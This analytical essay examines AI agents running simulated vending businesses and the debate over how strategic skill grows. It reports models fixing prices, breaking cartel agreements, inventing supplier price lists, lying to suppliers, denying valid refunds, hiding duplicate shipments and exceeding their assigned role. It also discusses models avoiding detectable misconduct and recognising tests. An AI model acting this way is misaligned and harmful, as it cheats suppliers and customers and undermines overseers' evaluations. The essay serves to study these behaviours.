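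Andon Labs reports that Claude Fable 5 initiated every cartel in the five Arena games it played against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in June. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its invitations. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. NeuronFeed describes a case in which Fable 5 publicly refused to fix prices while privately planning to match its competitors'. Competition law mostly targets agreements, so a seller that refuses one and then matches its competitors' prices may get much of the benefit of a cartel without joining it.

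Five games are too few to compare the models' habits, so Andon Labs ran 24 more in an internal business simulation. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of its 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many messages to other agents, which gave it more chances to make a deal. The extra messages can't explain the whole difference, because the share of Fable 5's messages about coordination was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

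### Opus 5 and the models after it

Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its July games. It suggested price floors and dividing the market by product type, and it planned to break its promises by undercutting the other sellers on the most profitable items. Altogether it broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one.

These counts would be more informative alongside the number of agreements each model made, since a model that makes more deals has more to break. It also matters who cheats first. Opus 5 broke the agreed price when it dropped to $2.14, but Sol had already made the agreement worthless. Even so, Opus 5's 11 breaches in six games are too many to dismiss as replies to other sellers' cheating, and it planned some of them while still negotiating.

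Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 started selling wholesale and offered rivals discounts only if they charged retail prices that suited it. It threatened a price war if they refused. It also planned to install a second machine, although its job was to manage one. According to TechRepublic, the model recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements.

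In September, none of the three new models that Andon Labs tested colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times. But all three lied to suppliers in their solo games. In one email, Opus 5.5 invented a price list. Its previous distributor had charged about 1.2 times what the model took to be each product's benchmark value, and it wanted to pay a new supplier 0.95 times that value. It therefore multiplied the real prices by 0.95/1.2, or about 0.79, and claimed that the distributor had charged these lower prices "for months", though it had used the distributor for about three weeks.

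A simpler lie immediately got Opus 5.5 a lower price. It was paying $1.35 for a soda and had failed to get its supplier to lower the price to $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it already paid $1.00, and the competitor matched that price, which was 26% less than Opus 5.5 was actually paying.

Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler that charged $2.55 to match a price of $2.45. Two steps later, it falsely told another supplier that the wholesaler charged $2.45. It also lied to rivals, refused most refunds, and wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments from the suppliers that sent them. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to a supplier. It also kept goods it hadn't paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

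The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 shows that a single measure of conduct would be misleading. The newer model takes no part in cartels, but it still invents prices and denies customers refunds they are owed.

### Planning and opportunism

The wholesale schemes are the best evidence of planning. A seller that supplies its rival at a discount gives up profit now for influence over the rival's prices later, and it has to work out how much the rival needs the goods. Opus 5 combined the discount with a threat, which gave rivals reason to accept the deal and not back out. Opus 4.6's cartel also took planning because it had to bring in three competitors, any of whom could have ruined the agreement by staying out.

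Most of the other misconduct took much less thought. To ignore a refund request or keep an extra delivery, an agent only has to notice that nobody will penalize it. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens and carried no clear penalty. False quotes take more thought, especially a list as carefully scaled as Opus 5.5's, but each was used in a single negotiation with someone who couldn't check it. Grok 4.7's policy on duplicate shipments falls between the two. The first duplicate arrived by luck, but the agent wrote the policy down, which ensured it would keep the next one even after it had forgotten the first.

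The AI agents that ran office shops in 2025 rarely showed these bargaining skills. They gave stock away to people who asked nicely, whereas the Arena agents looked for what a rival needed and charged for it. But the Arena agents were dealing with programs, which may be easier to exploit than journalists in a newsroom.

### Did misconduct pay?

| Reported in 2026 | Result | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
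| April | GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 used clean tactics; Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds |
| May | Opus 4.8 lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 colluded, but otherwise behaved better than Opus 4.7 |
| June | Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 initiated every cartel |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol about $7,400, Opus 5 about $7,000, Kimi K3 about $3,200 | Opus 5 broke by far the most agreements |
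| September | GPT-6 Sol $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094, Grok 4.7 $7,930 | All three lied to suppliers; none colluded |

The model that colluded most never won in these rounds. Only the comparison between Opus 4.7 and the better-behaved Opus 4.8 clearly favours misconduct, but Opus 4.8 had many other problems, including its empty machine and overpriced Coke.

Some of the misconduct was clearly profitable, such as the lies that cut supplier prices by 40% and 26%. But the results don't show whether misconduct raised or lowered profits overall, because they compare whole models, which also differ in how well they buy, price and restock. Those skills probably matter more over a year than a few days of high prices. To isolate the effect of misconduct, Andon Labs would have to run the same model with and without permission to lie and collude.

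An agent can gain very little by ignoring refund claims. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over the six games in July, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. The difference is about $108 a game, so if both faced similar claims, Opus 5 saved less than 2% of its final balance by ignoring its customers. In a real shop, it might also have lost those customers.

### What the instructions asked for

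In its published instructions for Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs tells the agent that it will be judged "solely" on its bank balance. Opus 4.6 was also told to do whatever it takes, according to a Sky News report republished by Radio Royal. In the Arena, the agents also have to outdo each other. A web page titled *Andon Labs*, which contains notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview (the company's report on its tests of the model), quotes instructions that threatened less profitable agents with shutdown.

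An agent told to outrank its competitors has an extra reason to cheat. In the two-seller example, if both sellers keep to the price floor, each earns $13 a day and neither gets ahead, but a seller that breaks it gains a lead of $25.60 in one day. Such an agent benefits most from an agreement by using it to trap its rivals, as Sol did with the $2.15 floor. Some of the treachery in the Arena may therefore be a sensible response to the contest that Andon Labs set up.

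But the instructions can't explain why models behaved so differently in the same games. GPT-5.5 turned down cartels that Fable 5 proposed and Opus 4.8 accepted. Evidently a model under pressure to win could still refuse to collude, and GPT-5.5 did no worse for refusing.

Clearer rules might have prevented much of the misconduct. TechRepublic cites another test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which an explicit instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst escalation in every model tested. A company that let an agent set prices could similarly ban cartels and false quotes. The Arena results are better evidence of what an agent does when its employer mentions only profit than of what it would do under such a ban.

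### Did the agents think it was a game?

The models' written reasoning often refers to being in a simulation. Fable 5 considered leaving a refund unpaid because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 considered whether collusion could get it reported, noted that the simulation allowed messages between competitors, and went ahead with it. In another case it declined to collude, reasoning that this was risky and probably against the rules.

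Andon Labs finds that when Opus 4.8 refused to engage in misconduct, it was usually for fear of the consequences rather than on ethical grounds. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had turned down collusion because it considered ethics and integrity more important than short-term gains. The difference could matter outside the simulation, since an agent that behaves well only to avoid punishment may misbehave when it believes nobody is checking. But a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why it acts, and a few quoted passages can't establish how often each motive appeared.

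Fable 5's awareness that it was in a simulation doesn't explain all its choices. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then later in the same game considered presenting a pricing agreement as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. An agent that thought nothing in the game mattered should have had no need for deniability and no objection to fraud. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoided acts that were easy to detect more than acts that did serious harm, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

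Critics of these findings object that the models were playing a game as instructed. Bluffing is accepted in poker, and well-timed betrayal is part of the skill in Diplomacy. Real firms also bluff about competing quotes and resist paying refunds. On this view, a model that suspects it is in a simulation and tries to win has done nothing wrong, and may behave well when real people are involved.

Petersson accepts part of this. According to Inc. Russia, Andon Labs' researchers acknowledged that the models knew they were in a simulation and that the runs were observations, not a sound basis for ranking models by trustworthiness. But Petersson argues that people can usually tell a game from real life, while nobody has shown that current models can do so reliably. If a model treats a real business as another test, or even suspects it is one, believing it is in a simulation no longer excuses its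 behavior.

His reply is a good reason for caution, but it puts the burden of proof on the models without showing that any of them has made this mistake. The real businesses provide some evidence, since Luna misled job candidates and Mona misled city officials. But neither agent organised a cartel, and both ran on different models from the ones that behaved worst in the Arena. The objection also has less force when judging skill, because even a fair bluff in poker shows that the player can judge what her opponent will believe.

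### Anthropic's own rating of Opus 5

TechFeed reports that Anthropic announced on 25 July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. TechFeed dates the Arena round to the day before. RuntimeWire presented the Arena results as a direct challenge to Anthropic's claim.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic compared Opus 5 with other recent models, whereas in the July games it was compared with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Opus 5 could deceive less often than Opus 4.7 and still behave worse than those two models. A model could also be honest in most situations but lie when its instructions reward only profit, and its low average rate of deception would then be a poor predictor of how it would negotiate with a supplier.

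The two assessments may also measure different things. Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 never lied directly to customers but deliberately ignored their valid refund claims. A test for false statements alone would miss this. Cicero could similarly hide an attack without writing anything untrue. A broken promise is a lie only if the agent already meant to break it when making it. Opus 5 did this when it planned to undercut its partners while still negotiating with them, and its invented supplier quotes were also lies. Anthropic's rating may be accurate as a comparison between its own models, but a firm that used Opus 5 to buy stock or set prices would learn more from the Arena.

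## Whether strategic skill has risen gradually

Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in every July game, while Opus 5.5 stayed out of them. This was an abrupt change in behaviour, but Opus 5.5 may have been just as able to organise a cartel. The dispute over whether skill itself rises gradually is older than these trials, and began with forecasts about systems far more powerful than the models that ran shops in them.

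### The case for continuous change

Researchers use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that very powerful AI will change the world a great deal before incredibly powerful AI arrives. He reasoned that people build and use a slightly worse version of a technology first because it is easier to build and almost as useful. He made this view testable by predicting that world output will double over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

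Christiano expected AI's usefulness to rise fairly evenly because developers optimise for it. Human evolution looks like a counterexample to gradual progress, since chimpanzee brains are about a third the size of human ones, yet chimpanzees have almost no technology. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for technology, and that a process can change smoothly on the measure it optimises while other measures change very fast.

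By Christiano's reasoning, the trials should show a series of models that are mediocre at running a shop before one that is brilliant at it. More worryingly, the same reasoning implies that models could quickly get better between releases at fixing prices and inventing supplier quotes, because developers presumably don't train them to do either.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in a published 2021 exchange with Christiano. He accepted that every powerful system will have precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, for example, but none was simply a Flyer that went 80% slower. In his example about strategy, an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have good reason to do nothing suspicious, whereas one that could hide everything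 might act. A slight improvement in its skill at hiding could therefore change its behaviour completely. Something similar could happen in the vending games, where Opus 4.8 mostly refused misconduct because of the possible consequences. A model slightly better at judging when nobody will punish it might stop refusing.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

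### The sharp left turn

The best-known statement of the opposite expectation is Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects a "sharp left turn", when at some point an AI will start to work well far outside the situations it was trained for, and will master subjects such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without practising its most impressive feats. He also uses humans as his example, because they far outdo other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity although evolution never selected their ancestors for building aircraft. The turn doesn't require an AI to redesign itself, since humans overtook the other animals without being able to rewire their own brains.

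Soares also expects good conduct to generalise less well than skill. He imagines a developer that trains its AI in video games and simulations and finds it easy to direct, but whose training fails when the AI's abilities suddenly increase. If he is right, a model's restraint in a simulated price war is weak evidence of how a much more capable successor would behave.

A turn of this kind should make one model much better at shopkeeping, bargaining and Diplomacy at about the same time, without special training in any of them. No model in these trials has improved in this way. But Soares would expect unremarkable scores right up to the turn, so the lack of a sudden jump is only weak evidence against him. He admits that people who doubt his view now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late. He says that he might change his mind if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp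 turn. He doesn't specify them, but running a profitable vending machine is unlikely to be one.

### How smooth progress can look sudden

Some leaps come from the choice of measure. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, examined abilities that seemed to be absent from small language models and to appear suddenly in large ones. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer has L tokens. Roughly,

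share of answers entirely right = pᴸ

average number of wrong tokens = L · (1 − p)

Gradual improvement can look sudden when only perfect answers count. Suppose a model has to produce a five-token answer, and its chance of getting each token right rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9. The average number of wrong tokens falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, but the share of entirely correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Schaeffer and his co-authors found the same pattern when GPT-3 models of different sizes added four-digit numbers. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tasks, over 92% of the claimed sudden gains appeared under two measures that give no credit for partly correct answers.

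Small samples can also make gradual improvement look like a leap. When the researchers gave the GPT-3 models more problems, small models that had seemed unable to do arithmetic scored above chance. The vending games are few enough for this to matter. A model that organises a cartel in one game out of twenty, on average, has a 74% chance of organising none in six games. If a slightly more inclined successor then organised one, it would seem to have acquired the skill suddenly.

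If progress looks sudden because of how it is measured, all-or-nothing scores should jump while graded ones, such as a bank balance, rise more evenly. The largest jump in the bargaining trials fits this pattern. In PieArena, GPT-4.1 added up the value of a package correctly 5.4% of the time and GPT-5 did so 99.6% of the time. If a package had eight terms and one mistake spoiled the total, accuracy per term would have risen from 69% to 99.95%. That gain is smaller but still very large between two generations, so the measure probably explains only part of the jump.

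Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that real leaps are impossible, and later researchers have reported some. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) retested models at different stages of training on multiple-choice exams, using graded measures such as the probability they gave to the correct answer. Scores still began to improve only after the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time.

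### The arithmetic of long tasks

Long tasks exaggerate small improvements even more. Sinha and colleagues work out what happens if an agent's accuracy at each step never changes and any single error is fatal:

chance of finishing n steps = pⁿ

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

- p is the chance of getting one step right.
- H is the length of task, in steps, that the agent finishes with probability s.

A year in Vending-Bench 2 takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Treating each message as a step gives these results:

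| Reliability per step | Finishes 3,000 steps | Finishes 6,000 steps | Length finished half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Almost never | Almost never | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 5% | 0.2% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 74% | 55% | 6,931 steps |
| 99.999% | 97% | 94% | 69,314 steps |

If each row were a new generation of models, errors would fall steadily, with each generation making a tenth as many as the one before. But someone who checked only whether an agent finished 3,000 steps would see the first two generations fail and the third usually succeed.

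Differences between rival models grow in the same way. In a single turn of Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps, while the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4, completed 432. Under the formula, a lead that large requires an error rate about one-fifth of Claude Sonnet 4's.

### When an agent can recover

In a shop, most errors are not fatal. Andon Labs ends a run early only over unpaid fees, so an agent can pay a fraudster, lose a few hundred dollars and carry on. A simple way to allow for this is

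chance of finishing = [1 − e · (1 − r)]ⁿ

where e is the chance of an error at each step and r is the share of errors that the agent repairs in time. An agent with 99.9% reliability that repairs nine errors out of ten finishes 3,000 steps 74% of the time, just like an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none. Better recovery can therefore do as much for an agent as greater accuracy.

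Scoring in dollars also makes errors matter less, because each one subtracts from the total instead of reducing it to zero. At 99.9% reliability, an agent averages about three errors in 3,000 steps. If each error costs $100, the agent loses about $300 over the year, compared with $30 at 99.99%. That improvement in reliability raises the chance of a perfect run from 5% to 74% but adds only $270 to the balance.

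The first Vending-Bench was closer to the fatal-error model, since its agents rarely recovered after misreading a late delivery. Some of the later gains may come from better recovery from mistakes. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, saw signs of this in software work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compares failed runs and notes that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than an older GPT-4 model, which tended to repeat failed actions.

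It is hard to confirm from success rates whether strategic skill has risen gradually. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a person. At such a rate, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. The constant rate suggests that agents seldom recover from errors. People still succeeded on more than 20% of twelve-hour tasks, whereas a constant failure rate would have left them at about 6%. People may be better at correcting themselves, though Ord noted that mixing people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

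He later withdrew the hypothesis. Ord concludes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. But Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves can't establish this either, because they mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance with a hard one. It gets through the first hour 50% of the time. Of the attempts that survive, 82% also get through the second hour. Neither kind of task has become safer, but the success rate rises because most attempts at hard tasks have already failed.

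Zhao proposes comparing repeated runs of the same task. In METR's older data, these runs are evidence against a steady or falling failure rate for the five leading models, but only under assumptions that we can't check against the data. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained its human times. Average vending balances are even less informative, so we can't use them to tell whether the record holders made fewer errors or corrected more of them.

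### Extending the record scores

The best average balance rose from $5,478 to $15,515 in about 9.5 months, between November 2025 and September 2026. Two simple calculations extend this rise to $63,000, the amount Andon Labs estimates a good strategy could earn.

If the record keeps growing by the same percentage:

monthly growth = (15,515 / 5,478)^(1/9.5) − 1 ≈ 11.6%

time to $63,000 = ln(63,000 / 15,515) / ln(1.116) ≈ 13 months

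If it keeps growing by the same number of dollars:

monthly growth = (15,515 − 5,478) / 9.5 ≈ $1,057

time to $63,000 = (63,000 − 15,515) / 1,057 ≈ 45 months

The record would reach $63,000 in October 2027 on the first calculation and in mid-2030 on the second. Andon Labs' own trend line in late September 2026 rose by only $822 a month. At that rate, reaching $63,000 would take about 58 months.

None of these dates is a forecast, because the two calculations rest on only two scores, from different developers and based on five runs each, and the simulation gives no reason to expect a particular growth curve. The $63,000 figure also describes a hypothetical player. By mid-November 2026, constant percentage growth would have taken the record to about $20,000 and constant dollar growth to about $18,000, but the next record, set by Gemini 4 Carbon, was $16,484. That one score has a wide margin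 of error and doesn't refute either path, but it shows how little the calculations can be trusted even a few months ahead.

Andon Labs' straight line accounts for 95% of the variation in its record scores (R² = 0.95). A separate line through the records of Chinese models fits even better (R² = 0.98) and trails the first by about 111 days. These fits support a gradual rise less strongly than they seem to, because a record can never fall and a straight line will closely fit almost any short series that only goes up.

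Dollars also don't measure skill in equal units. Profit depends on the margin per item multiplied by the number of items sold, so it accelerates when an agent steadily improves both. An agent that makes $1 on each of 20 items a day earns $7,300 a year before the machine's fee. If it raises both its margin and its sales by 50%, it earns about $16,400, and if it does so again, about $37,000. But an agent that already fills every slot and serves every willing customer may become much more skilful and earn hardly any more.

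### Progress in the five skills

The vending balance combines several skills, and the evidence for each is uneven.

| Skill | Comparable results from successive models | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon coherence | Vending-Bench 2 balances, in part; METR's task lengths | Upwards among the best models |
| Bargaining | A few pairs of models in PieArena; supplier prices for some vending models | Mixed |
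| Resisting manipulation | Payments to fraudulent suppliers, for a few models | At least one sharp reversal |
| Predicting others | None | Unknown |
| Making or breaking agreements | None with the same opponents | Unknown |

The evidence for a steady rise is clearest and longest-running for coherence, the skill that least requires an opponent. Leading agents now keep working through the simulated year, whereas the best model in early 2025 often stopped selling within months. METR's 2025 results show a similar trend in software tasks, where the length of task that the best models complete half the time doubled about every 207 days. But Ord points out that METR's tasks involve no interaction with other agents.

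In bargaining, one component skill can improve sharply without improving the overall result. Grok 4 was far better than Grok 3 at adding up the value of a deal, yet the two took similar shares from other models. Skill can also decline between versions. Opus 4.8 was worse than Opus 4.7 at both haggling with suppliers and avoiding fraud. The trials in real shops can't supply the missing evidence on manipulation, because the tricks, the tools and the customers kept changing.

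For the other two skills, researchers have tested whether particular models can predict a Diplomacy board or use an opponent's priorities, but they have not repeated the same test on several generations of models. The competitive vending games do cover several generations, but the rivals change each round, so a model may look like a better cartel organiser only because its rivals were more willing to collude.

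Press comparisons often overlook differences in test conditions. Futurism compared the failure of the Wall Street Journal's office shop with Opus 4.6's success in simulation and called the newer model a major improvement. Opus 4.6 may well be better at running a shop, but it never had to deal with the Journal's journalists.

### A specialist before the generalists

Meta's Cicero reached human-level play in fast games of full-press Diplomacy in 2022. More than two years later, a general-purpose model running a shop in Anthropic's office was selling metal cubes below cost. Most people would find running the shop much easier than playing Diplomacy, so AI systems do not master strategic tasks in order of how hard people find them.

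The order is less strange given how engineers built each system. Cicero could not have run a shop, but for Diplomacy it had over 125,000 human games to learn from, exact rules, a purpose-built planner and a fresh start every two hours. The shopkeeper had no comparable training, and its work had no fixed list of legal moves.

Both sides of the continuity debate can cite Cicero's success at Diplomacy. Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players at the board game Go, broke the trend in Go performance even though it contained little new technology. Cicero similarly combined planning methods and language models that already existed separately. But its success had almost no effect outside Diplomacy, which fits Christiano's view that broad usefulness grows more evenly than performance in one narrow field.

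People monitoring AI for dangerous strategic skill may underestimate it if they test only general-purpose models. In 2026, a 12-billion-parameter model that Tabacof and Joglekar had trained as a seller outscored two much better-known models that had only been given a prompt. A developer with good data and a clear measure of success could train a model to be much better at one strategic skill than the general-purpose models of the same year.

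### A gradual frontier and unpredictable models

The best result by any model in Vending-Bench 2 has risen in steps of between 2% and 46%. That is reasonably gradual for a simulation in which the record holder changed five times in a year.

The frontier is much less useful for predicting how the next model released will perform. Models released in September 2026 had averages ranging from $5,422 (Claude Fable 5.1) to $15,515 (GPT-6 Astra). That gap is as large as the frontier's entire rise over the previous ten months.

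Developers and forecasters can reasonably follow the frontier to see what is possible, but a business depends on the model it uses. An owner who switched from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 in May, expecting a slightly better buyer, would have paid about twice as much for stock.

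## Whether ordinary use would make strategic skill visible

Much of the hope that people will notice AI's rising strategic skill rests on its effect on business finances. Businesses want agents that can negotiate and plan, so they will deploy them as soon as the agents are worth their fees. Mistakes will then cost money and improvements will earn it, and firms watch both closely. A shop owner whose stock suddenly cost twice as much, for example, would see it in the accounts without having read a benchmark.

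### The case for visibility

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, whose large effects took time to appear. They separate three processes that run at different speeds: researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, and people and institutions adopt the products. In fields where mistakes are serious, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators change slowly.

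If they are right, early users will see the agents fail while little depends on them, and everyone else will have time to learn from those failures. The real shops fit this pattern. Anthropic's agent started with a fridge and some baskets, and Petersson says Andon Labs moved on to a café once vending machines had become too easy.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that benchmarks predict economic effects, because benchmarks measure progress in methods and are a poor guide to whether a product is useful. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that readers who warmed to their view after GPT-5's disappointing release may have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, Opus 4.8's bad year in the vending simulation doesn't support their view, and GPT-6 Astra's record doesn't count against it.

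Their argument is strongest on the harm an unnoticed skill could do, because a skill that few firms rely on can't do much harm. It is weaker on bargaining and deception, where people can be harmed without adopting AI themselves. A wholesaler that has never used AI can lose money to a customer's AI agent by email, and no regulator has to approve the exchange first.

Accounts also record only what somebody has tried. When Andon Labs asked the agent running its Stockholm café to justify the opening hours, the agent concluded from past sales that the hours were ideal because the café sold nothing outside them, but the café had never opened at any other time. An owner can misjudge an agent in the same way. If nobody has told the agent to bargain hard, the accounts will contain no hard bargaining, even if the agent is capable of it.

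### Skill behind a helpful manner

Anthropic and Andon Labs both blame much of the shopkeepers' soft bargaining on training that rewards helpfulness. If they are right, changing the instructions could reveal more skill than changing the model. Anthropic reports that better prompts helped stop unwise discounts in the second phase of its shop, though it changed much else at the same time.

A change in an agent's behavior can also look like a gain in skill. At the Stockholm café, Gemini agreed to a customer's request for a 99% discount. The GPT model that replaced it was much harder to manipulate, but it also turned away an influencer who claimed 17,000 followers and offered to promote the café in exchange for something free. Petersson thought that offer might have been worth taking. An owner who saw only the refusals could easily conclude that the new agent was better at bargaining, though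 it may only have been more likely to refuse.

If a model shows a strategic skill once a single sentence is added to its prompt, that skill probably won't stay hidden for long in common situations. Prompts are easy to change, and a business that loses money on discounts will probably rewrite its prompt within days. But once a successful prompt spreads, the skill could appear in many businesses at once, leaving their suppliers and customers little time to adjust.

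Researchers could test whether a model has strategic skill that ordinary use doesn't show by putting it through the same negotiations under several instructions, from a vague request to be useful to a strict order to maximise profit. If its earnings rise to the level of a strong bargainer's, it had the skill all along. If it holds out longer but loses deals, only its manner has changed. The larger of the two models that Bergemann and colleagues trained held out longer and lost deals as a seller after imitating tougher negotiators, and it earned less.

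Training can change how much strategic skill a model shows without anyone outside the company noticing. Petersson says that Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 described removing a part of the model's training that was meant to develop business skills. He offers this as an explanation for the model's poor year, but nobody has tested it. Restoring some of that training would be one test. If Opus 4.8 recovered after a handful of examples, it had probably kept the skill but stopped using it, whereas needing all of the training again would mean it had lost the skill.

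### Skill that nobody has drawn out

Weak elicitation can make a capable model look incapable. Rewriting a few prompts, for example, raised Devstral-Small's wins from three in ten Diplomacy games to nine. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) shows how weak elicitation can also distort comparisons between model generations. It tested a different ability, asking 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. It scores each model by AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

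An earlier study chose questions to suit GPT-4.1 and used them to test every other model too. When Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model, scores rose by up to 0.08. The newest OpenAI model they tested scored only 0.05 higher than the oldest, so a poor choice of questions could hide a larger improvement than the one between those two models.

Ordinary use may well be the best way to elicit strategic skill. Thousands of firms will try different prompts and tools and copy whatever works. This kind of work makes up much of the gap that Narayanan and Kapoor see between models and products. But it happens after release, when the first to discover a new skill may be the people it is used against. Firms also have good reason to keep a profitable prompt secret.

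No experiment can prove that a skill is absent, but researchers can judge how likely that is by plotting a model's score against the effort they spend on prompts, tools and practice. If the score stops rising despite the efforts of several independent teams, that suggests a real limit, whereas steady improvement with every revision, as in the Diplomacy games, suggests that the limit is still some way off. A single failed attempt at training is also weak evidence that a model lacks the capacity for a skill. For example, the smallest Gemma seller seemed unable to learn bargaining until Tabacof and Joglekar tripled its learning rate.

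### Losses that the loser doesn't notice

Bargainers know their own limits but can only guess the other side's. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 for a used printer and the seller would accept $80. If the seller's agent talks her into paying $98, she still pays $2 less than her limit and may be pleased. Her accounts won't show that she paid $8 more than the $90 an equal split would have cost her. The simulated supplier that matched Opus 5.5's invented quote was no better informed, because it saw only a new customer who appeared to have a good price elsewhere.

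Small losses do add up, though, and a wholesaler with thousands of customers could compare its margins on sales to agents with its margins on sales to people. How many deals it needs depends on how much the results vary anyway. A standard approximation is

n = 2 · (2.8 · σ / δ)²

- n is the number of deals needed in each of the two groups.
- σ is the standard deviation of the result of a single deal.
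- δ is the average loss per deal that the wholesaler wants to detect.
- The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real loss, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

If a skilled agent costs the wholesaler an extra $2 per deal and results normally vary by $10, the wholesaler needs 392 deals with agents and 392 with people to detect the difference. A large distributor can make that many deals, but someone who sells a car every ten years can't.

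Even the distributor has to know which customers are agents, and an agent may not disclose that it is one, as Luna did not with some job candidates. If most customers start using agents at about the same time, the distributor also loses its comparison group and sees only that business has become harder. It may not learn until long afterwards, if ever, that agents caused its losses.

Controlled bargaining experiments can uncover such losses because researchers set both reservation prices in advance. They could also ask the losing side how well it thought it had done. If that side received a small share of the surplus but was highly satisfied, that would be good evidence of skill that ordinary use conceals. Roughly equal shares would suggest there was no advantage to conceal. Outside the laboratory, an online marketplace could randomly assign sellers to deal with people or with AI agents, then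 compare the prices they got for the same goods.

### Models that suspect a test

Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for the ability to tell a test from real use. The records that Li and colleagues gave their models included 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For each record τ, a model answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test, and its score was

P(eval)(τ) = (1/K) · Σ vₖ

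where K is the number of questions and vₖ is 1 if the model's answer to question k was "test" and 0 if it was "real use". The AUROC values calculated from these scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best. Given one record of each kind, Opus 4.6 would rank them correctly about nine times in ten.

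Li and colleagues treat these values as upper bounds on what a model would notice unprompted, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one by itself. They did not measure whether the models act on what they notice.

A model's written output is an unreliable guide to what it has noticed. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six open-weight models, whose internal activity anyone can inspect. In every model, a simple measurement of that activity separated test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet when the models answered 1,000 questions from an honesty test three times each, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it suspected a test. The internal signal also barely predicted which answers would contain such a sign, with correlations below 0.19. The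 signal may partly reflect differences in style between benchmark questions and ordinary chat, but searching an agent's reasoning for phrases like "this is a test" is still likely to miss cases.

#### Does suspicion change behaviour?

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews mixed evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes how models behave. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding thoughts about being tested to models' reasoning, or removing them, changed how often the models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar changes to the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on their answers. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found effects that varied in size and direction between models.

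The disagreement may arise partly because recognising a test and reacting to it are different abilities. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Nayan and colleagues (2026) found that the two vary independently. Newer models' higher scores on *EvalDetectBench* therefore don't show that their behaviour in tests is becoming less representative. But the possibility has already disrupted safety work. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

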